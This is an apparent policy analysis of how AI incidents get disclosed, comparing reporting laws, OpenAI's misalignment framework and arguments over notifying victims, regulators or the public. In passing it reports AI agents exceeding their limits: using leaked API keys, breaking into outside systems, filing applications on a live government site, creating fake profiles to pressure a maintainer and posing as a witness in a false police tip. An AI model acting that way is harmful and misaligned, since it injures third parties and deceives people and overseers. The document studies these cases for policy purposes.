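Neither Canada nor Australia had a general law on AI incidents when its own incident occurred. Canada had come closer, with a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that would have required the company responsible for a high-impact system to notify a federal minister if the system's use caused, or was likely to cause, material harm. Here too, the notice would have gone to the government. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. Australia consulted in 2024 on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, then decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing law.

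Political pressure has led one company to change its position. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. That wait explains at least part of the notice delay. By admitting this, OpenAI also conceded the main point about timing, which is that a company can tell an affected party something useful before it knows everything.

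### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI announced a policy on such disclosures on 16 September 2026, six days after it emailed Services Australia and eight days before the Australian public heard. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* covers "misalignment", OpenAI's term for cases in which AI systems fail to follow human values and safety goals. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, said the company was acting voluntarily because no industry-wide framework set explicit disclosure standards.

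*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer, and the company says these will generally be complex and involve third parties. It may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, though it may have to withhold details because of security, legal or responsible-disclosure obligations.

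So the public will usually wait longest to learn about cases that affected outsiders. This is reasonable, because OpenAI may need to let a victim fix a vulnerability before disclosing it publicly. But the deadlines are for publication, and Fried and Sabin mention no time limit for telling the third party privately, which ought to happen quickly.

OpenAI's own staff also decide whether an event counts as misalignment and which track it belongs on. An employee who thinks a case was wrongly withheld can appeal only to the company's senior leadership. OpenAI says that the framework favours transparency when an event's significance is uncertain, and that it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Currently, nobody outside the company can check which cases it left out. Under the definition above, Tumbler Ridge would probably never have entered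 the process, because the danger came from the user and not from a model acting against its instructions.

The company published six reports with the framework, all about unreleased research models or training runs. It did not include the Medicare incident, which may have been considerate, since publishing then would have caught the Australian government unprepared. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a case in which an internal model searched public code repositories for leaked API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a paid service, then found one and used it. The key's owner was therefore affected on a small scale, but neither Constantin nor Fried and Sabin mention anyone telling the owner.

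The six reports also leave unclear how long the delay was. OpenAI introduced them as behaviour it had observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about eleven months before publication. Both can be true if the company discovered that incident long after it happened.

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* may bind the company more firmly. It has a section on external reporting and "critical safety incidents", the term used in California's SB 53. That law makes the commitments in a large developer's published safety framework legally enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A promise of direct notice would therefore be easier to enforce in such a framework than in a blog post.

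### How far reports reach beyond the authorities

The AI laws require incidents to be reported to officials, but none requires anyone to contact the victim. Most of the exceptions lie outside those laws. Breach notification statutes require individuals to be told, but only when personal data is involved. The voluntary federal practices also name affected parties. A 24-hour report might go directly to an affected party if the endangered organisation happened to be a police force.

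OpenAI's service for software developers has a more practical exception. According to OpenAI's technical documentation, customers can receive automatic safety alerts when its monitoring flags one of their requests. Each alert includes reference numbers that help the customer find the affected work in its own records, and shows whether OpenAI has paused the request. It gives at most a category of concern, with no transcript, and the customer can't conclude from it that the model has stopped or that anyone has undone its earlier actions. The notice is direct, fast and detailed enough to act on, but it goes to paying customers. A stranger whose server the customer's agent had entered would still depend on the customer to pass the message on.

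| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | By when | What affected parties and the public see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringement | No required notice; an authority may order a warning to end users |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident that a deployer identifies | Deployer | Provider, then importer or distributor and authorities | Immediately | People hear that high-risk AI is used in decisions about them, but need not hear that it failed |
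| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Serious incident with a model that has systemic risk | Developer | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2, 5, 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | No required notice; reports are confidential |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | No required notice; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
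| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same definition as California | Frontier developer | Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | No notice to affected parties in METR's summary |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Same definition as California | Frontier developer | Emergency management agency and attorney general; for imminent danger, a suitable authority | 72 hours; 24 for imminent danger | No notice to affected parties in METR's summary; whistleblowers may be able to go public |
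| US securities rules | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Publicly traded company | Investors, through a public filing | 4 business days after finding it material | The public sees the filing; no separate notice to affected parties |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | SI control incident; some practices also cover near-misses | Companies that train or test capable agents, voluntarily | Affected parties, government and the public | No binding deadline | Both are meant to hear, at the company's discretion |
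| OpenAI's misalignment framework | Behaviour that OpenAI classes as misalignment | OpenAI, voluntarily | The public | 6 or 12 business days; longer for most complex third-party cases | Published reports; no stated deadline for private notice |
| OpenAI's safety alerts | A customer's request that its monitoring flags | OpenAI | The customer | Automatic | The customer sees a category of concern; third parties see nothing |

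## Four views on who should be told

The AI laws in force in 2026 require reports to officials but seldom to anyone else. Whether that is a mistake depends on what notification is meant to achieve. Some people want companies to tell those affected directly. Others want companies to tell a regulator first, in confidence. A third group wants companies to tell everyone, and a fourth would leave most of these decisions to the companies. Hardly anyone holds any of these views without qualification. The demand for direct notice comes mainly from affected organisations and politicians, while researchers on incident reporting have mostly written about regulators and databases, which may be one reason why the laws focus on officials.

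### Tell the affected people directly

People who learn of an incident can respond to it. A firm can fix the vulnerability that an agent used, and a person can claim compensation while the evidence is still fresh. People can also correct false beliefs that the incident gave them. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, revealed that agents running on an Anthropic model had targeted real people during a hacking test. According to a letter that the Office of Rep. Casar published that month, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it. Unless somebody told that person, they might have gone on believing that the profiles belonged to real people who cared about the code.

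Officials who complained about late notice in 2026 objected to more than a lost chance to act. Eby objected that OpenAI had met his government and said nothing. Albanese disliked both the manner and the timing of OpenAI's message to Australia. The Philadelphia police were angry even though their spam filter had caught the false tip and they had lost nothing. Futurism's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) quotes a department statement saying that its safeguards had limited the impact, but that this did "not diminish the seriousness" of an AI system posing as a witness. The department also wanted no more incidents that affected city systems "without the city's knowledge".

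This complaint makes sense if a company owes people the truth about what its system did to them, but little sense if notice is only a way to limit damage. Most people think that a driver who dents a parked car should leave a note, even if the dent is trivial, and that calling the driver's own insurer doesn't replace the note. The owner has a claim to know because the car is theirs. By the same reasoning, a developer can't excuse itself from telling the people affected by deciding that the harm was small, since that is partly for them to judge.

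Members of Congress have treated affected parties as a separate audience from government. The 22 members who signed the August letter asked Anthropic for its internal protocols on when to report incidents to each. In September Casar listed those protocols among the questions Anthropic had not fully answered. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Anthropic was following a rule when it quickly notified three organisations in July, or had simply made a good decision in that case.

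Supporters can also point to how rarely anyone repairs the harm. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) examined the responses to 1,060 AI incidents in AIAAIC, a public repository that volunteers compile mostly from news reports. They drew partly on restorative justice, which starts from the needs of the person harmed and relies on acknowledgement, apology and dialogue. Somebody acknowledged the harm in 54% of cases, a category that includes public protest, and the party responsible made some kind of statement in 51%. Only 15% of cases involved any remedy, and 6% involved compensation. A language model did most of the sorting, with 87% accuracy on the type of action when checked against human coders. News reports may also have missed private settlements, but the gap between acknowledgement and remedy is still wide.

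These figures support direct notice only loosely. They suggest that public statements seldom lead to repair, but private letters might not either. Xiao and colleagues begin with a New York City law that requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software but not to correct any bias found. A duty to notify could fail in the same way, by informing victims without making them better off.

Telling people about an incident might sometimes only hurt them. Suppose the family in the Philadelphia case had received a letter explaining that an AI model had invented a witness to their relative's murder, and that the invention had gone straight into a spam folder. They could do nothing with the information, and it might reopen their grief. The best reply is that the news coverage was going to worry every family with an unsolved case anyway, and a call from a detective would have spared most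 of them that worry. But this reply only justifies telling people who were directly affected by an incident.

### Tell a regulator first, in confidence

Reports to a regulator mainly benefit people whom no incident has affected yet. Each of the companies that Claude and Gemini entered could see, at most, an intrusion into its own systems. An authority with prompt reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could have noticed that all four used the same testing contractor and asked the other developers to check their records weeks before they went public. It could also have verified the facts, which a small firm without access to a developer's logs can't do.

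Zaheed Kara argues for stronger official reporting in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research centre. California officials had by then said that the attack on Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold. The EU did hear of it, but its rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige the developer to share the lessons with competitors. Kara wants mandatory reports to cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use, when most of the 2026 intrusions happened. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents, and developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix what failed. Kara also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. This would directly help victims such as Hugging Face, which announced the attack before the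 public knew whose agent was responsible.

Supporters of confidentiality argue that a useful report must set out candidly what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew at the time. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that these details are as valuable to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects a lawsuit will let its lawyers write the report, and engineers at other companies will learn less from it. Kara proposes trying out safe harbours, which shield a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports early and honestly.

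*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews incident reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. Wei and Heim found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold someone accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. In their example, few companies will voluntarily report their mistakes to an agency that can fine them for those mistakes. They suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a protected channel for learning and a public complaints channel that can trigger an audit.

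There is also a moral argument for this approach. Society gives up some of its chance to punish a company in exchange for information that may spare other people the same harm, and those people may far outnumber the victims of the incident. But the existing victims bear much of the burden, and nobody has asked them whether they accept this.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published a broader scheme. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose three kinds of report to an independent outside body: mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports about events outside the mandate, and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each kind is inadequate alone. For example, they found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't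 compare. They also want an independent board to investigate significant incidents, as accident investigators do in transport.

This proposal gives affected people a role as witnesses, and developers may well need them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It adds that when an incident affects many people slightly, the company may be unable to detect it unless those people report it. But people can only report what they notice. At least two of the three organisations that Claude models entered had noticed nothing, so a citizen reporting form would have been useless to them. The scheme works much better if somebody first tells victims what happened.

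Government interest in this approach grew quickly in the autumn of 2026. After Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials. Reporting to officials is usually harder than the visa case suggests, because the victim in that case was part of the government. A private company in the same position would have depended on officials to pass the news on.

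Officials may not pass on what they are told. Arnold and Llerena, who favour stronger reporting laws, warn that if reports sit in an agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. GovAI concedes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the companies, their victims and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. Australia's government waited two weeks after receiving OpenAI's message before it told the public. The best defence of reporting to regulators is that they can disclose an incident while keeping the analysis confidential. Victims need to know when an agent entered their systems and what it touched, but they don't need the engineers' account of who missed the warning signs. I think this is right, but accepting it means accepting most of the case for notifying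 victims directly.

### Tell everyone

The company often doesn't know whom to notify, which may have been true for most of the systems that ran malicious code from Anthropic's test. A public notice with dates and technical signs would let owners check whether their systems were affected. Publication also reaches people who never had contact with the AI system but live with the consequences, such as the residents of Tumbler Ridge.

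A second reason is distrust. If a company tells its victims and a regulator in private, the company and the regulator decide what goes on the record, and both may have something to hide. Anthropic told Casar that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the three break-ins. Casar called this "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate" while the company withheld its logs. He wanted the logs published, along with a report as thorough as OpenAI's and the full findings of the evaluator METR. Anthropic had already committed to an independent review by METR, which answers part of the objection if METR can publish what it finds.

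Outsiders have been useful when they had information about an incident. Arnold and Llerena describe how, within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, academics, sceptics and employees of competing developers publicly asked about the test environment and the models' incentives. Few of them worked for a government, so a confidential report would have reached hardly any of them.

The AI Incident Database is the best-known attempt at a public record that neither companies nor agencies control. It collects media reports that anyone may submit, and editors review them before publication. In September 2023 it held 2,813 reports on 547 incidents, according to Dixon and Frase, which gives readers about five accounts per incident on average to compare. Sean McGregor, the safety researcher who launched it, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database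 Gains Support* (2025) that openness also protects good companies, because without reliable official statistics people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible. He compared AI with aviation, where travellers can know how safe flying is per mile because the government counts the accidents.

However, a database built from press reports has the same gaps as press coverage. Dixon and Frase note that volunteers are not guaranteed to capture every incident. Wei and Heim add that such databases often lack the technical information developers would need to learn from them, that most of the top contributors come from civil society, and that their effect on accountability beyond public awareness is uncertain. These limits suggest that a volunteer database is not enough by itself, and they are a good reason to want companies to publish more.

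Publication can also harm the victims. An account of a break-in may identify a company that would rather fix its systems quietly. Published chatbot conversations may expose the private affairs of people who had no part in the incident. An opinion piece in Independent Australia says that 87% of Australians are more concerned about privacy than they were five years ago, and that only 4% trust AI companies to use personal information responsibly. It proposes putting standardised summaries in a public register and sending fuller, confidential reports to regulators. It also warns that a register without meaningful content would be a public relations exercise.

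Summaries are a sensible way to protect privacy, but the more identifying details an editor removes, the less likely victims are to recognise their own cases, which is one of the main reasons for publishing. The organisation that had not answered Anthropic's message might have read the July post, which named no victims, and still not known that the post described its own case.

### Leave most disclosure to companies' judgement

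Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bloomberg Government that disclosure mandates are well intentioned but "sometimes they can backfire" and yield little useful information. He said that overly sweeping requirements for a national incident database would burden developers and deployers and lead to needless data collection. He also thought such a law would be hard to pass because reports could open companies to litigation. He would instead focus reporting on critical incidents that involve specific capabilities.

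The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for the leading AI developers, takes a similar view. It says that not every anomaly, near-miss or false alarm will meet the threshold for a formal report, and that voluntary channels are generally better for those that don't. It is concerned that overly broad reporting triggers could discourage people from sharing early warnings informally. For example, a safety team that now mentions something odd to a counterpart at another company might first have to ask a lawyer whether the remark creates a legal duty.

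This view has some force because developers carry out so many test runs. Even if only a tiny fraction contained something strange, a rule that covered every oddity would make the serious cases hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues say wider reporting may burden the authorities as well as the companies, particularly if people have to read the reports. They also give the opposing argument that some harms look insignificant one at a time and become severe only in aggregate. If a company filters out small events, neither it nor anyone else will see that pattern.

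Companies have reasons to finish an investigation before they speak, because early statements are easily wrong or misread. OpenAI's disclosure framework allows extra time for complex cases. When Anthropic announced three incidents in July, it counted only those from its cybersecurity evaluations. By October it had also disclosed the visa applications, the earliest from May, and the false tip in Philadelphia, all of which came from other kinds of test. Casar had already asked whether the company could affirm that the three break-ins were the only ones. If Anthropic had waited until October, it could have given a fuller answer the first time, but the three organisations would have spent the summer unaware that anyone had been in their systems.

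There is also a moral argument for discretion. People who receive a false alarm may spend money on an investigation, lose sleep or stop using a service that was safe. The company usually knows more than anyone else about whether an alarm is justified, and a duty to tell the truth does not require it to pass on every suspicion.

But the company also has the most to lose from disclosure, which makes it a poor judge of its own case. Voluntary disclosure also perversely brings more scrutiny to companies that offer information than to those that hold back, as Arnold and Llerena observe. Congress responded to Anthropic's detailed July post eleven days later with a letter containing 17 questions. Google kept quiet about its own break-ins, and nobody outside the company could question it about them until a newspaper reported them.

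Defenders of discretion can reply that a narrow reporting mandate would deal with the worst abuses and leave the rest to companies' judgement. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a nonprofit that supports a national incident database, proposes nearly the same division. She told Bloomberg Government that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while reports of near-misses and operational failures could be voluntary. Under that rule, however, reporting most of the 2026 intrusions would again have been optional. The argument for finishing an investigation before telling anyone also applies better to public announcements than to private messages, as OpenAI in effect conceded when it apologised to Australia.

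### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears if different people can receive different amounts of detail at different times. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require a simple notice first and a thorough report afterwards. They were writing about reports to government, but the same arrangement would suit victims. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a summary of a paper led by Noam Kolt of the University of Toronto, also envisions developers sharing safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. The case for confidential reporting to a regulator does not require the regulator to be the only recipient.

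Legal protection for companies can also coexist with public scrutiny. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes liability protections, or credit from regulators for good faith, for firms that disclose near-misses, and public support for independent databases that would cross-check the industry's reports. Near-misses are the easy case because there is usually nobody to compensate. If the same protection applied to incidents that did harm someone, victims would lose nothing if it only shielded firms from regulators' fines. But if it also blocked victims' own lawsuits, it would take away the redress that direct notice was supposed to make possible.

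Some conflicts will remain however carefully a legislature drafts the rules. A victim may show a notice to a lawyer or a journalist, so a company that tells the victim can't count on secrecy. Notifying thousands of victims effectively makes the incident public. Someone also has to be told first, and an authority that wants time to verify a report is asking the victim to wait.

### Six disputes about facts and practice

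Someone who thinks companies owe victims the truth may want victims to be told directly, even if telling them does no practical good. For everyone else, the choice among the four views depends largely on six questions.

- Does news coverage suffice? If reporters give affected people an accurate account soon enough, a letter from the company adds little except courtesy. If the coverage is late, vague or wrong about who was affected, the letter may be the only usable information they get.
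- Are notices useful to the people who receive them? Supporters of direct notice assume that recipients can protect themselves or seek redress. Sceptics expect most people to ignore the message, or to worry about something they can't change.
- Does disclosure improve conduct? Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that if suppliers know their customers will disclose problems, they have an incentive to fix them earlier. Companies could also learn to issue well-written statements and change nothing, and Xiao and colleagues found some evidence of reform in only 28% of their cases.
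- Does a duty to tell drive concealment? The worry is that companies will write less down, or will look less hard so that they have nothing to report. Thierer thinks that reports invite litigation, while Jeanmarie argues that a company in a well-designed system gains documented evidence that it acted reasonably.
- Do incident details help attackers? Those who favour confidentiality fear that a published account of a break-in will serve as instructions for the next one. Colman's view is that when companies hide a breach, "only the bad actors, the hackers, the state level groups" know about it, in which case silence mainly disadvantages the defenders.
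- Can anyone find the affected parties in time? A notice is worthless if the developer can't identify the owner of a server, or if the message reaches an inbox that nobody reads. Where the search would take months, an early public notice may be the better choice, even for someone who would prefer to write to each victim privately.

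## Whether news coverage can stand in for direct notice

A news report may reach people whom a company has not told about an AI incident, including some the company could never have traced. But reporters miss many incidents, and readers can seldom tell from even a good article whether they were affected.

### What reporters can do that a company can't

Reporters publish what insiders tell them. In its account of Tumbler Ridge, The Wall Street Journal reported the debate among OpenAI's employees about calling the police, which a company would be unlikely to describe in a letter to bereaved families. The same newspaper reported Gemini's break-ins before Google had said anything publicly. A notification law can require a company to disclose certain facts, but the company's lawyers will probably keep it from disclosing anything more.

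The press can also publicise what outsiders find. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page describes a $439,000 report on welfare compliance that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a government department. Academics reportedly noticed that it cited works that don't exist and misstated a court judgment. Deloitte later acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee. The page lists the wrongly cited scholars among those harmed. A duty to notify them would have applied only once Deloitte knew of the errors, which other academics pointed out.

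Reporters' questions produce statements that companies would not otherwise make. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors had tagged 163 news reports as responses from the companies responsible. Only about 3% of these contained an official statement the company had volunteered. The others described the reactions of victims, legislators and other people, or quoted something a journalist or regulator had obtained by asking. Companies often blamed someone else in these quotes. When a sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, a spokesperson said that customers could adjust the model themselves. Even an evasive answer like this helps victims a little, because they learn which company to complain to.

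Sometimes no known company can send a notice. Richards and colleagues found that neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of the incidents, and 80% of those involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. In one well-documented case, AI-generated nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, in 2023. The first recorded response was a letter from one parent to the others. News coverage then spread the story far beyond the school, and opinion writers joined calls for stronger laws.

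### Newspapers and corporate conduct

The best evidence that news coverage makes companies behave better comes from older industries. Campa (2018), in *Press and leaks*, studied toxic emissions from US plants between 1996 and 2009. The government already published each plant's figures in a register, so she could study the added effect of newspaper coverage. After newspapers covered their emissions, plants that made consumer goods cut them by 29% relative to plants that got no coverage. Editors don't choose plants at random, and a plant with an unusually bad year might have improved anyway. But emissions in the two groups had shown no difference in trend before the coverage, which makes that explanation less likely.

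Plants with more newspaper headquarters nearby also emitted less, but again only in consumer-goods industries. In an earlier draft, Campa (2012) modelled a possible explanation, in which firms cut emissions in advance because they fear that newspapers will report them and consumers might then buy less. That fear may have been exaggerated, since only 4% of the 20 largest polluters in each state received any coverage when the annual figures came out, according to Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment*.

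Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, studied violations by publicly traded US firms after local daily newspapers closed. They collected 26,450 violations at 10,647 facilities between 2000 and 2017, on matters such as workplace safety, pollution and fraud against the government. They identified 33 newspaper closures, which affected 1,357 facilities in 49 counties. They measured the change from the three years before each closure to the three years after, and compared it with the change at facilities in places that had not lost a newspaper. Penalties rose by 15.2% and the number of violations by 1.1%. At a smaller group of facilities with emissions data, toxic releases rose by 18.3%.

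Two further results count against the explanation that a declining local economy both closed newspapers and led firms to cut corners. The increase was concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper, where a closure would matter most. It also appeared when Heese and colleagues looked only at closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a classified-advertising website that took revenue from newspapers and had no obvious effect on factory safety.

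The 15.2% figure is less precise than it looks. The main analysis used the logarithm of one plus the dollar amount of penalties, and most facilities pay no penalty in a typical year. With so many zeros, the percentage this method gives depends partly on whether penalties are measured in, say, dollars or thousands of dollars. Heese and colleagues write that their results also hold under a method better suited to zeros, but they don't give the size of the effect. Because they could count only violations that the authorities had detected, the true increase may have been larger.

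Regulators therefore knew about every violation in the data. Talking Biz News quotes Heese as explaining that a firm can pay a penalty without any effect on its reputation if the local media don't make a fuss. This is a problem for the view that companies should report only to officials, because it suggests that official penalties deter less when nobody writes about them. Companies' own statements may also become less reliable without local coverage. *When the Press Falls Silent* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that firms were more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after local newspapers closed, especially large firms with good reputations.

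None of these studies covered AI companies. A developer that sells a chatbot to the public depends on consumers, much as Campa's consumer-goods firms did, and may respond to bad publicity in the same way, but a testing contractor with a few corporate customers has less reason to. The little direct evidence on AI is discouraging. Richards and colleagues found a handful of official responses, in which companies promised to learn from the incident but didn't tell the public what they had learned or would change.

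Coverage also depends on somebody bringing the story to a newsroom. *Impacts of Information Subsidies and Community Structure on Local Press Coverage* (1995) examined 373 Midwestern daily newspapers. Press kits from an environmental group appear to have prompted some of them to run a story on toxic releases, mostly by leading editors to assign their own staff. Direct notice to victims could likewise make coverage more likely and better informed, since any recipient can forward the notice to a reporter.

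### How news reports become incident records

Overviews of AI incidents rely heavily on collections of news reports. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two best-known collections work. One of them, the AI Incident Database, held 1,460 incidents at the time. It depends on contributors, who mostly submit articles they happen to have read. Just 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, so its contents depend a great deal on what a small group reads.

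The OECD's monitor is mostly automated, with language models sorting clusters of articles from a news platform. By the same date it had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of these are duplicates, because the system processes news in four-day windows and may count an old event again when a later article covers it.

The OECD monitor's automated labels can be arbitrary. OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* gathers articles from June 2026 about an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. Forbes and Yahoo Finance ran articles with the same headline, but the monitor labelled the Yahoo version a hazard and the Forbes version "complementary information", its category for background and follow-up. An error like this hardly matters in a count of thousands, but it could mislead someone who searches the monitor for an event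 that affected her.

Neither database was designed to notify victims. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that they mostly contain high-level information. That is enough for spotting trends, but the owner of a server needs the date of an intrusion and the technical traces it left, which news articles rarely include.

### Which incidents reporters miss

An incident enters a database only if someone detects the harm, recognises that AI contributed to it, keeps a record and passes the record to someone who publishes it. Mengesha and colleagues describe these steps as filters, each of which removes some incidents. They contrast a shocking answer from an American chatbot, which passes through easily, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and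 a new system replaces the model before anybody identifies the pattern.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that 46.9% of incidents in the AIAAIC repository were in the US, compared with 6.5% in the UK and 5.9% in China. It is hard to believe that China, with more than a billion people and a large AI industry, has only an eighth as many incidents as the US. Language explains part of the gap, because the AI Incident Database draws almost exclusively on English-language reports, according to Richards and colleagues. Research on news coverage tends to have the same limitation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared six countries but used mainly English articles, and only from outlets that don't require a paid subscription.

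Reporters also tend to miss harm that builds up slowly. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that gradual harms rarely reach the AI Incident Database or AIAAIC, because both define an incident as a single event. For children, these harms include emotional dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents. Direct notice would share some of this weakness, since a company can't easily tell when a teenager became dependent on its product.

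A company's records can reveal harm on a scale that reporters can't see. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which people in the US sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. For 2025 they found 12 entries, six of them about individual people. They estimated that the 12 entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 conversations. Most of that total presumably came from entries about general patterns, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The press had named or described a few of the people in these conversations, and only the chatbot companies had any means of finding the rest.

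Companies seldom use their public filings to fill such gaps. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 9,001 AI incidents with companies' mandatory US securities filings. For 1,901 of the incidents, they had filings from both before and after. Half of those involved a type of risk that the company had never disclosed, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2%. The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. In one undisclosed case, from November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, so the outlets lost much of the audience they might have told about it.

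News outlets may also cover individual incidents less as AI failures become routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public interest in AI raises news-based incident counts, while familiarity lowers them by making each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that underreporting is by far the stronger effect. Three break-ins by Claude made headlines in July 2026, but the three-hundredth probably wouldn't, even though its victim would need the information just as much.

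### Places without local news

Local reporters matter most for incidents in their own area, such as faulty software at a hospital or a false facial-recognition match by the police. In 2026, 238 of the roughly 3,100 US counties had no local news source, 26 more than a year earlier, according to Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026). The country lost 170 newspapers between July 2025 and August 2026. About 5,400 remain, 40% fewer than in 2004. New outlets have replaced only a small part of this loss, with 287 startups identified since 2022, according to Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026).

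A county can have a newspaper and still get very little reporting. The Southern Illinoisan has three news reporters for an area the size of Massachusetts and New Jersey combined. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* classifies 70% of US counties as severely under-covered.

The stories about OpenAI and Google came from a national newspaper with a large staff, so these closures would not have prevented them. But if a hospital's software harms patients in a town without a local news outlet, there may be no reporter to ask whether the hospital has told those patients, and no obvious place for residents to read the answer.

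### Hearing the news from a reporter

Little research has examined how victims of AI incidents are affected when they first learn of the incident from a reporter. News-based databases are poorly suited to the question because they rely on other people's accounts. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, every incident was reported by a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none includes a child's own account.

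Institutions that often deliver bad news care about the order in which people hear it. The US military generally withholds a dead service member's name until 24 hours after it has told the family. The practice is based on the reasonable assumption that relatives suffer more if they learn of a death from a broadcast. This is a good reason for direct notice after a death or serious injury, as at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI could have asked the police to pass on a message to the families. It is a much weaker reason after an intrusion that damaged nothing.

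Learning of an incident from the press has other disadvantages, even when the news isn't distressing. A business that learns of a break-in this way finds out at the same time as its customers, and may have to answer their questions before it knows the facts. It can ask the reporter for details, but the reporter usually doesn't have the developer's logs. If the headline is misleading, as police said of the Tumbler Ridge story, the victim may also start with a false idea of what happened.

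### Media notice in US health privacy law

US law already requires some organisations to notify people through the press. Under the breach notification rule of HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, a hospital or insurer that exposes unsecured patient records must write to each affected patient without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects more than 500 residents of one state, the organisation must also notify prominent media outlets serving that state by the same deadline, but this does not replace the letters.

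If the hospital lacks current contact details for fewer than ten patients, the rule lets it reach them by telephone or other means. For ten or more, the hospital must give "substitute notice": a conspicuous notice on its website's home page for 90 days, or one in major newspapers or broadcast media where the patients probably live. Either version must include a free telephone number that people can call to find out whether the breach involved their records. That number is probably the most useful part of the notice, and an ordinary news article offers nothing similar.

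Media notice under HIPAA has gaps. The hospital has to inform the outlets, but they don't have to publish anything. The threshold applies state by state, so a breach affecting 5,000 patients, 100 in each state, would not require media notice. Where local newspapers have closed, a notice to the state's largest outlet may never reach the affected patients.

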